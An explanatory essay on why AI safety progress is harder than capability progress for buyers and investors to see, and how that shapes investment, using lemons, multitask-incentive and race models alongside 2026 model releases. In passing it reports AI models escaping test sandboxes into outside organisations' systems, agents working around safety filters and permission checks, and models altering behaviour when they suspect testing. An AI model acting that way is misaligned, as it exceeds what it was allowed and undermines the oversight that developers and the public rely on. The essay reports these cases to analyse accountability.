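# Why AI safety progress is harder to measure and sell than capability progress, and what this does to investment

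## What buyers of AI can see before they buy

Companies that build AI models improve them by making them able to do more and less likely to cause harm. Customers and investors can see added ability fairly easily, in published scores and in their own trials. Added safety consists mostly of harm that did not happen, and nobody can point to the particular fraud or accident that a safer model prevented. People disagree about how much this difference affects what companies spend on safety, starting with how much a buyer can find out.

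A capability advance means that an AI model can do more tasks, or do the same tasks better, faster or more cheaply. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes a typical example. OpenAI reported that its November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Its tasks imitate multi-step professional work.

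A safety advance is a reduction in the chance or size of harm from a model of given capability, whether the harm comes from error, misuse or the model's own unwanted aims. The definition holds capability fixed because a stronger model may make fewer mistakes simply by being stronger, and it can also do more damage when it goes wrong. Companies sometimes put a number on safety advances too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

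### Whom a failure harms

An AI model's failures most directly harm the customer using it, so customers have a strong reason to care about them. A model may invent a figure in a report or leak a confidential file. When it works as an agent, acting through software tools instead of only answering questions, it may also delete something that nobody can restore.

Other failures harm identifiable outsiders, such as the target of a fraud or a cyberattack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, also during tests.

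The widest harms fall on the public. Someone could use a model to help make a biological weapon, or people could lose control of an AI system that pursues aims nobody gave it. A customer shares in that danger only as one person among billions, so most of it is an externality, the economists' term for harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller.

A single failure can harm both the customer and other people. For example, an attacker who hijacks an AI office assistant through malicious instructions in an email may copy the customer's files and then write to everyone in the customer's address book.

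### Who is buying

Consumers usually try a free version of a chatbot before buying a subscription, so they can judge its tone, its speed and whether its answers helped. But they tend to ask about subjects they don't know, which makes it hard for them to judge how often the model is wrong.

Software developers, who build their own products on top of a model, can judge models much better. They can run the same hundred tasks through several models and compare the results and the bill, or they can look up someone else's comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from an independent testing firm, lists Anthropic's November 2026 model first of 74 on the firm's index of ability, with a score of 65, and last of 73 on cost, at $26.54 per task. A newcomer can see within a minute that the model's high ability comes at a high price.

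Enterprises also use pilots, security reviews and contracts. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a note for these customers from the advisory firm Forrester, describes how Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to catch attacks and abuse, and when it keeps data longer. A company's lawyers can read those terms before signing, but they have to trust Anthropic to follow them.

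Governments buy software much as enterprises do, but some can examine AI models more closely. Forrester mentions a White House executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to share their most capable models with the government before release. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

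Investors want to know what customers will pay for a model, since they aren't buying it themselves. To estimate this, they can use sales figures and the same benchmark rankings everyone else sees. For information on safety, most of them can read the system card. They can fairly easily work a lead on a coding benchmark into a sales forecast, but it is hard to say what they should do with a slightly lower chance of catastrophe.

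### Search, experience and credence

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a shopper can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which a shopper can judge only through use. A shopper can see the style of a dress in the shop, but has to eat a brand of canned tuna to judge it. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after using the good, or can judge only at great extra expense. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so never learns whether the operation was needed. In such markets the seller knows more about quality than the buyer does, which economists call information asymmetry.

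An AI model has qualities from all three groups. Coding skill is close to a search quality, because a trial costs little and the code either runs or fails. Reliability is an experience quality, because a model that handles nineteen invoices correctly may get the twentieth wrong, and a customer learns the error rate by processing invoices for some months.

Resistance to misuse is harder to classify. A business may eventually notice if attackers keep hijacking its agents, but it will not notice a stranger using the same model to write convincing fraud letters, since its own service does not change. For the paying customer, resistance to this second kind of misuse is a credence quality.

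Alignment, the match between a model's aims and those its developer intended, belongs at the far end of the scale, but even the credence category fits it imperfectly. Darby and Karni's surgeon knows whether the appendix was diseased, whereas an AI developer may not know how well aligned its model is. After the July disclosure, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which dated from January and which its first search of about 141,000 test transcripts had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. That search found nothing else as serious. Still, Anthropic took months to learn what its own model had done, even with complete records that no customer has.

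### One release, checked line by line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The table lists claims from the announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), beside findings from the model's *System Card* (2026), with a rough judgement of how long a buyer would need to check each one.

| What Anthropic reported | Where | Who bears the harm or cost if it is wrong | When a buyer could check |
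|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work costs 40% less than with Opus 5 | Anthropic, announcement | Customer | An afternoon |
| Cut a web app's page-load times in 39 of 40 attempts | Anthropic, announcement | Customer | An afternoon |
| Much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions | Anthropic, announcement | Customer, sometimes outsiders | A year |
| Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection | Anthropic, system card | Customer and outsiders | A year, in part |
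| As an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared | Anthropic, system card | Outsiders | Never, in practice |
| Lacks the ability to help create novel biological or chemical weapons at the level of Anthropic's higher threshold | Anthropic, system card | The public | Never |
| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" | Anthropic, system card | The public | Never |

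Buyers can check Anthropic's capability claims by trying the model on their own work. Prices are also public. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, alongside the prices of dozens of rival models. Tokens are the small chunks of text by which companies meter use. The Chinese news report *Anthropic深夜放大招* (凤凰网, 2026) says Opus 5.5 led four rival and earlier models on seven of the nine tests Anthropic published, and trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on business processes and research. On a test of financial research that required checking every number and quotation, 16 of its 18 reports met the standard, while two earlier Claude models produced none that did. Anthropic picked these demonstrations, and the model may do worse on a bank's own reports, but the bank can find that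 out within days.

Buyers need longer to check claims about how agents behave. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it will obey the attacker, and customers learn how well a model resists this partly by being attacked. Bad behaviour can also be too rare to show up in a short trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so a trial of a few hundred completions would very probably contain none.

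A year of careful logging might settle such questions, but the product changes within a year. By 9 November Anthropic had launched new models again (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Customers who judge reliability by experience are therefore usually judging a model that the seller has already replaced.

The refusal finding shows that buyers can see the benefit of a change to a model more easily than the risk. Opus 5.5 also helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models Anthropic compared. A security team would notice that helpfulness on the first day, but it would have little occasion to see the model fail to refuse malicious requests. The team also could not repeat Anthropic's test, because Anthropic ran it without the extra safeguards it applies in its products.

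Buyers notice those safeguards mainly as a nuisance. Anthropic says it has temporarily set a wider margin against jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get round a model's restrictions, while it works to reduce how often its filters block innocent requests. 凤凰网 adds that the company passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. A buyer can therefore run into a blocked request or a weaker answer within an afternoon, but never experiences the benefit, which is that someone else's attack was prevented.

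Buyers can rely only on the developer's judgement about harms to the public. Testing a model's usefulness for making weapons takes specialists. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had participants work on demanding scenarios with a 16-hour limit and had graders score the results. Even with such tests, the verdict depends on where the company sets the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of that model's system card, calls such assessments "ultimately a function of vibes". Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed it.

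The word "low" in the table's last row rests on a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment on eight main claims, including that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more prevalent than the company believes. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Opus 5.5 during its automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated situations on which the model achieved the company's best scores to date. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 36% of the transcripts the model apparently treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. A buyer able to build its own audit would face the same difficulty. Waiting would not help much either, because a year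 without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk is very low or only fairly low.

Launch announcements sometimes report safety less precisely than capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives a coding score that rises from 10.3% to 70.6%, but says that alignment "improves on or matches" the older model on "most measures". System cards contain hundreds of pages of safety results, though, and OpenAI's fall from 48% to zero is as precise as any coding score. But buyers have no way to rerun the tests. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house.

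Many argue that buyers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see, so developers have too little reason to invest in it. Defenders of the market answer that safety does sell, because businesses will not give important work to a model they distrust. Others argue that even perfectly informed buyers would pay too little, because the worst harms fall on other people. Some critics worry most about the measures of safety that buyers can see, because a company can score well on them without making anyone safer.

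## The case that buyers cannot see safety, so developers underinvest in it

Companies in most industries have commercial reasons to make safe products, so anyone who thinks AI developers spend too little on safety has to explain why those reasons would be weaker in AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield offered a detailed explanation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were working at OpenAI.

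The argument starts from ordinary product safety. Customers who can tell that a product is dangerous will refuse it or pay less for it. Its maker also loses reputation, and may face lawsuits or provoke new regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should therefore want to make its products safe. But this incentive works only if the company knows how safe its product is and customers can find out too, either before they buy or from the accidents that follow.

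Askell and colleagues doubt that customers or developers can reliably judge how safe an AI system is. Customers can't inspect a neural network, just as they can't inspect the software that flies an aircraft. They could wait and count accidents, but some accidents may be impossible to reverse. Developers can't test a model on every possible input or fully explain its decisions, and those who overestimate its safety will unintentionally spend too little on improving it. In other industries, the law makes up for some of this ignorance. But in 2019 little regulation was aimed at AI, and a developer that disliked one country's rules could move to another.

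Safety also takes time and money. A developer that launches first may win customers who then find it hard to switch, and it gets an early claim on scarce hardware and talent. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage may be weak, since later entrants can copy the first developer's research and learn from its experience in the market. To study a pessimistic case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. They argue that drug companies, which also want to launch quickly, have not abandoned safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

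### What happens when everyone gets the same price

The point about customers rests on an economic argument older than the AI industry. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, where a lemon is a bad car. Suppose that used cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and that each is worth 50% more to buyers, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers who know only the average won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and buyers will pay only about $560. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car.

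Unlike a car owner, who is stuck with the car's quality, an AI developer can choose how safe to make its model. Akerlof's reasoning still applies, because when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group.

Suppose five developers sell similar models in equal numbers. Making a model safer costs $4 per customer, and buyers would pay $10 more for a safer one. Buyers can't tell which models are safer, but they know roughly what share are, so they pay every developer the same premium, $10 multiplied by that share. If only one developer invests, the share rises from zero to one fifth and the premium rises to $2. That developer spends $4 per customer to earn $2, and its four rivals each earn $2 per customer without spending anything.

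| Developers that invest | Premium paid to all five | Gain to each that invests | Gain to each that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| 2 | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| 3 | $6 | $2 | $6 |
| 4 | $8 | $4 | $8 |
| 5 | $10 | $6 | – |

Each of the five developers would be $6 better off if they all invested than if none did. Yet whatever the others do, each earns $2 more by not investing. If all five invest and one stops, its gain rises from $6 to $8 and the others' gains fall to $4. The next one to stop goes from $4 to $6, and so on until nobody is investing. Every developer would sign a contract that bound all five to invest, but none would be the first to invest without one.

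With only two developers, each would move the premium by $5, so each would spend the $4. On these numbers, a developer invests on its own if it has more than 40% of the market, so a crowded market is worse for safety than a concentrated one.

Buyers might test each model themselves instead of assuming it is average. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) explain in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* why access to the product may not be enough. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran cleanly during official emissions tests but polluted more on the road. Regulators had the cars and could have tested them differently, but no test covers every driving condition, and Volkswagen knew which ones the official test covered. Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that for any fixed test of an AI system, a system could exist that gets every test item right and everything else wrong. This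 is a worst case, and testers can guard against it by keeping the test secret or writing a new one each time. Buyers also may not need perfect information. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), partial disclosure steered people away from bad AI systems.

### Rewards for the work that shows

Employers have a similar problem when some of a worker's tasks are harder to measure than others, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing. Similarly, AI developers can measure a model's speed much more easily than its truthfulness, according to the online textbook chapter *AI Safety is Challenging*.

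In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks that compete, so that a day spent on one makes a further day on the other more tiring. The employer sees an imperfect measure of the results and pays a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. Noise in a measure makes the bonus partly a lottery. Workers dislike that, so the employer has to pay them extra to accept it. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, the best bonus for the first is

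b₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The first task is capability work and the second is safety work. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of one more day on each. C₁₂ is the amount by which a day on one task raises the worker's cost of a further day on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the equivalent amounts within each task. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the capability measure. The company should pay a smaller bonus for capability when safety is more valuable or the two tasks compete more for the worker's effort, because both reduce the numerator. More noise in the capability measure also reduces the bonus, by increasing the denominator.

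Suppose an engineer would spend four days a month on capability work and four on safety work without any bonus. Each extra day on one task raises the engineer's cost of the next day on that task by $100, and of the next day on the other task by $50. A day of either task is worth $600 to the company, which can measure capability perfectly, so the denominator of the formula is 1. The best bonus for capability work is $600 − $600 × 50/100, or $300 a day. With that bonus, the engineer does four more days of capability work a month and two fewer days of safety work.

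| Can the company measure safety work? | Daily bonus for capability | Daily bonus for safety | Days on capability | Days on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | $600 | $600 | 8 | 8 |
| With some noise | $450 | $300 | 8 | 5 |
| No | $300 | None | 8 | 2 |
| No, and it pays the full value of capability work | $600 | None | 12 | 0 |
| No, but a day of safety work is worth $1,200 | None | None | 4 | 4 |

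The second row uses the general formula, which allows for noise in both measures, with r times the noise in the safety measure set at 0.01. Across the first three rows, the value of a day of safety work to the company stays the same and the company sets the best possible bonuses, but the engineer's safety work still falls from eight days to two because it becomes harder to measure. In the fourth row, the company makes things worse by rewarding capability as though it were the engineer's only task. In the last row, safety is so valuable that the company does best to pay a fixed salary with no bonuses, as critics of test-based pay recommended for teachers.

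At an AI developer, an engineer who raises a model's coding score can show a manager the result within days. An engineer who spends a month looking for rare misbehaviour may find nothing, and the manager can't easily tell whether the model was safe or the search was poor. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving hard-to-measure tasks to different people, so that the company can reward measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. A developer with a separate safety team is following that advice. But a manager still has to divide staff and computing power between the safety team and the others, and the safety team's results are still harder to see.

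Executives might therefore need weaker rewards for sales and launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A hired manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to somebody else. Companies can also use rules where they can't use rewards. For instance, a developer could forbid any launch until the safety team has finished its tests, whatever bonus executives would get for launching sooner.

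Investors are harder to restrain than managers. A board can put a manager on a fixed salary, but shareholders earn their return from dividends and the share price. They will press for revenue and rankings if these affect the share price more than a small reduction in the risk of disaster does. Staff who own shares have the same interest, even if their bonuses are carefully designed.

### Racing against rivals

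Competition also discourages delay, since a developer that spends three more months on tests may lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

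The risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capability. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows even its own capability, because both choose complete safety. The risk is about 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if both capabilities are public.

A team that knows nothing has little reason to take risks, because a small cut in safety adds at least as much danger as expected benefit from winning. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to reduce safety, since it probably can't win otherwise. When everything is public, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because the second team could overtake a more careful leader by taking fewer precautions. With a lead of 1 or more, it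 can be completely safe and still win. Public information is dangerous because it lets teams know when the race is close.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, going from two teams to five lowers each team's chosen safety level to 0.4 and raises the risk from zero to 60%. The effect of information is less consistent. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 50% when neither knows any capabilities, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when both teams' capabilities are public. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge.

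The model includes no customers, but benchmark rankings give AI developers much of the information assumed in its public case, since the rankings show how far ahead or behind each company is. The model's finish line is less realistic. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final winner.

More information about rivals' capabilities can raise the risk in a race, but it doesn't always. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a longer race in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. The danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. If the firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, they find it harder to keep to a slower pace. A way to check on one another is useful to these firms because they respond to each other over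 the years, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects, partly because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

Trust between developers also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that would each slow down if the other did, but neither is sure that its rival would ever stop. When trust is low enough, they race until disaster strikes, which happens with probability one.

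*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports some of this behaviour in a laboratory. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised that player's own chance of a setback, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a limit of 90% than with one of 60%, but found no difference. When they searched the data for other patterns, they found that players more often chose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and this result held across the different versions of their analysis. The effect of falling behind was less certain, because its statistical significance depended on whether they accounted for a player's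 first move. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices than that they make such choices because they are losing.

### Which assumptions fit AI

AI companies mostly sell subscriptions or charge by use, and they face the same rivals every year, so the example with five developers is wrong to treat every sale as the last one. Askell and colleagues note that people cooperate more easily when they meet repeatedly. Suppose all five developers invest, and each will stop as soon as it notices that another has stopped. A developer that stops earns $8 once instead of $6, and then gives up $6 in every later period, so only a very impatient company would do it. But this threat works only if the other developers notice. As long as buyers believe that all five models are safe, the premium stays at $10 and the developer that stopped keeps all of it. That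 could go on for years with alignment, which even developers struggle to measure.

Buyers can also tell AI companies apart. Akerlof mentioned brand names as a remedy for buyers' ignorance, because a disappointed customer can avoid the brand next time. People who think safety sells rely heavily on reputation in their argument. In the example, a developer that invested in safety would earn back exactly its $4 if only a quarter of its premium depended on its own safety and the rest on the industry average. If safety cost $8, three quarters of the premium would have to depend on the developer's own record. Buyers of AI may well be able to judge each developer's reliability that closely, but they would struggle to do the same for misuse or alignment. The break-ins of July 2026 gave them little basis for preferring either OpenAI or Anthropic, since both companies had some to disclose.

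Customers may also find out that a company is careless and refuse its product. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this risk for a developer that skips precautions to work faster. If the developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, and the two divide the market according to speed, its share is 60% instead of half. A chance of exposure above one in six would outweigh that gain, leaving aside the money it saves on precautions and any prize for finishing first. A company that leaks its customers' files probably runs a risk that high, but one whose model helps strangers write fraud letters may not, because the victims rarely learn which model the fraudster used.

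The lemons argument also leaves out guarantees, which Akerlof listed as another remedy. A developer could promise to pay for its agent's mistakes, and that promise would be expensive for a careless developer to copy. This could work for a wrongly paid invoice or a deleted database, where the customer knows about the loss and can prove it. It would do little about harm the customer never notices. No company could honour a guarantee against catastrophe, since it can't pay out more than it owns. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to losses beyond that limit.

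Safety sometimes improves performance. An agent that doesn't delete files by accident is both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helped make ChatGPT both safer and better at following instructions. *AI Safety is Challenging* notes that researchers still dispute the method's overall effect because it may hide deeper misalignment. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative for work of this kind, so a bonus for capability encourages safety too. Safety and capability compete when safety means delaying a launch for tests or withholding something from customers. Askell and colleagues mention speed limits for self-driving cars and the revenue a company loses by refusing to build a facial recognition system.

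Even customers who see the risks clearly may not get a developer to spend enough on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where one developer supplies several competing firms, and it considers everyday errors but not catastrophes. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The agencies, not the developer, pay for such mistakes. The developer can charge them more for a safer model, but it must spend the money on safety before it bargains over fees. If its bargaining position gets it half of the gains, an improvement worth $10 million to the agencies brings it about $5 million, so it won't spend $6 million to make it. The agencies would cover the difference if they bargained together, but each bargains alone. The agencies themselves, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the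 industry's combined profit, because each trains its chatbot further to win business from the others.

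## The case that safety sells

Competition can also raise spending on safety, as it does among the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes a similar rivalry can develop among the companies that build AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it the "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can act responsibly and still succeed, and "market-like forces" then push its rivals to do the same. He agrees that competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks people underestimate the race to the top because it works through many separate decisions.

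On this theory, a safety-minded company should try to lead the industry. Amodei says a company can start a race to the top without being in the lead, but that a leader has more influence on its rivals. He admits that a leader also speeds up everyone's work on capability.

### How safety could pay for itself

The best-known example of safety work that improved the product is InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. They trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original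 GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a document, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for the work OpenAI's customers were doing, spending more on alignment was at that time a better investment than training larger models.

InstructGPT helped customers more than it helped other people. When the researchers asked for abusive text, its output was more abusive than GPT-3's because it was better at following instructions. People will pay for a model that does what they ask, including people who want to use it for fraud.

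Trust matters most to buyers who have to answer to somebody else. A bank that uses a model to read loan applications must explain any mistakes to its regulator, and a hospital may face a lawsuit. Their compliance staff can veto a purchase, so a developer has to satisfy them as well as the team that wants the tool. A detailed safety report can help even if nobody at the bank can repeat the tests, because the bank can show that it asked the right questions. But much of this demand comes from the law, since the bank worries about wrongly refusing a loan partly because a regulator may fine it.

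Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Recruits may be better than customers at rewarding safety, since an experienced researcher can ask a developer hard questions and understand the answers. But Amodei is judging his own strategy, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one.

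A safer model should also cause fewer incidents, and incidents can be very expensive. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer to comply. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that officials apparently knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. If so, the government punished one company for a weakness that its rivals shared. Penalties like that give a developer more reason to avoid attention than to be safer than its competitors.

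Some people outside Anthropic also expect the market to produce safety, though they disagree about how. A spokesperson for the chipmaker Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that thousands of startups and open-source developers were already making AI safer. Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for regulation that would protect established companies, and said this was "not a 'race to the top'". In Nvidia's view, safety comes from having many developers and doesn't depend on a leader setting an example.

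### What rivals have copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks through if-then rules. For instance, if a model became able to give serious help with biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it with stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

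The timing fits Amodei's theory, but the companies may have had other reasons. *Two Anthropics* suggests that shared regulatory pressure could explain why their frameworks look alike. There was some pressure, since 16 companies promised governments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also been promoting the idea. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes helping METR develop and pitch it in 2023, before he joined Anthropic and led a rewrite of its policy.

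A framework also takes little effort to write. The filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with biological weapons are better evidence, because they block some innocent requests from paying customers. Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. Yet *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has said rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's filters as a selling point against it, so the filters give at least some buyers a reason to go elsewhere.

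Voluntary practices can spread through the law even when customers don't reward them. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible, so they are more willing to require what developers already do. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic had hoped for such laws from the start, and they may be the most lasting result of its example.

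### What a sacrifice can prove

The press obtained an AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, and critics thought it too weak. One of them, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei replied on 21 October 2026 with a list of nine things Anthropic had done in the past year, which he said had been good for safety and very costly commercially.

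The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when a cost of this kind should persuade anyone. His main example was education. Employers can't easily see which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If a degree is worth the effort only for them, it identifies them to employers, even if they learned nothing useful. The same reasoning applies to developers that want customers to believe they are careful. An act separates careful companies from careless ones only if

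cost to a careful company < reward for being believed < cost to a careless company

Suppose the reward for being recognized as careful is $100 million, and a developer considers publishing every serious failure in its records. A careful developer has few failures, so it loses $40 million of business by publishing and comes out $60 million ahead. A careless developer has many failures and would lose $160 million, so it doesn't publish, and customers can tell the two apart. A donation to charity wouldn't distinguish them, because a donation of any size costs both developers the same. Both would give away $80 million to gain $100 million, and neither would give $120 million.

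The table applies this test to the nine acts, using the summaries in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The second and third columns are rough judgements.

| Act on Amodei's list | Main cost to Anthropic | Would it cost a careless company more? |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political hostility | Yes, if the state enforces the law |
| Put strict biological safeguards on its models | Lost sales | No |
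| Held back its Mythos-class models | Part of its lead | No |
| Published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Very little | No |
| Clashed with the US Department of War | Government business | No |
| Supported export controls | Hostility from chipmakers | No |
| Refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | No |
| Published extensive reports and system cards | Staff time and bad publicity | Yes, if it reports what it finds |
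| Put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund | The stock | No |

The delay to Mythos probably did the most harm to Anthropic's competitive position. Anthropic had models of this class in February but gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the delay had used up about half of the time before a rival caught up on that skill. Waiting would have set back a careless company with the same lead just as much, and even a careful company would have fallen behind by waiting four months if it had been only three weeks ahead. The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's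 position than of its character. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only a team with a big lead can choose complete safety and still win.

Customers also can't reward a sacrifice they don't know about. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, but according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei first revealed in October that the company had trained a model of that class by February.

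A careless developer could easily make a bad imitation of the biological safeguards by blocking every question that mentions a virus. This would annoy just as many biologists and still miss a skilled attacker who avoids the obvious words. Customers would see that both companies' filters were strict, but not whether either worked.

Public statements are even easier to copy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably when Amodei published another essay, this time calling for slower AI development (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), but their approval committed neither company to anything.

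Supporting SB 53 and publishing safety reports are the two acts that would burden a careless company more than a careful one. A careless company would have to build much of what the law requires from nothing, and it would have more embarrassing results to report. But it could avoid the embarrassment by testing less thoroughly or leaving results out, so safety reports distinguish careful companies from careless ones only if outsiders can tell whether the reports are complete.

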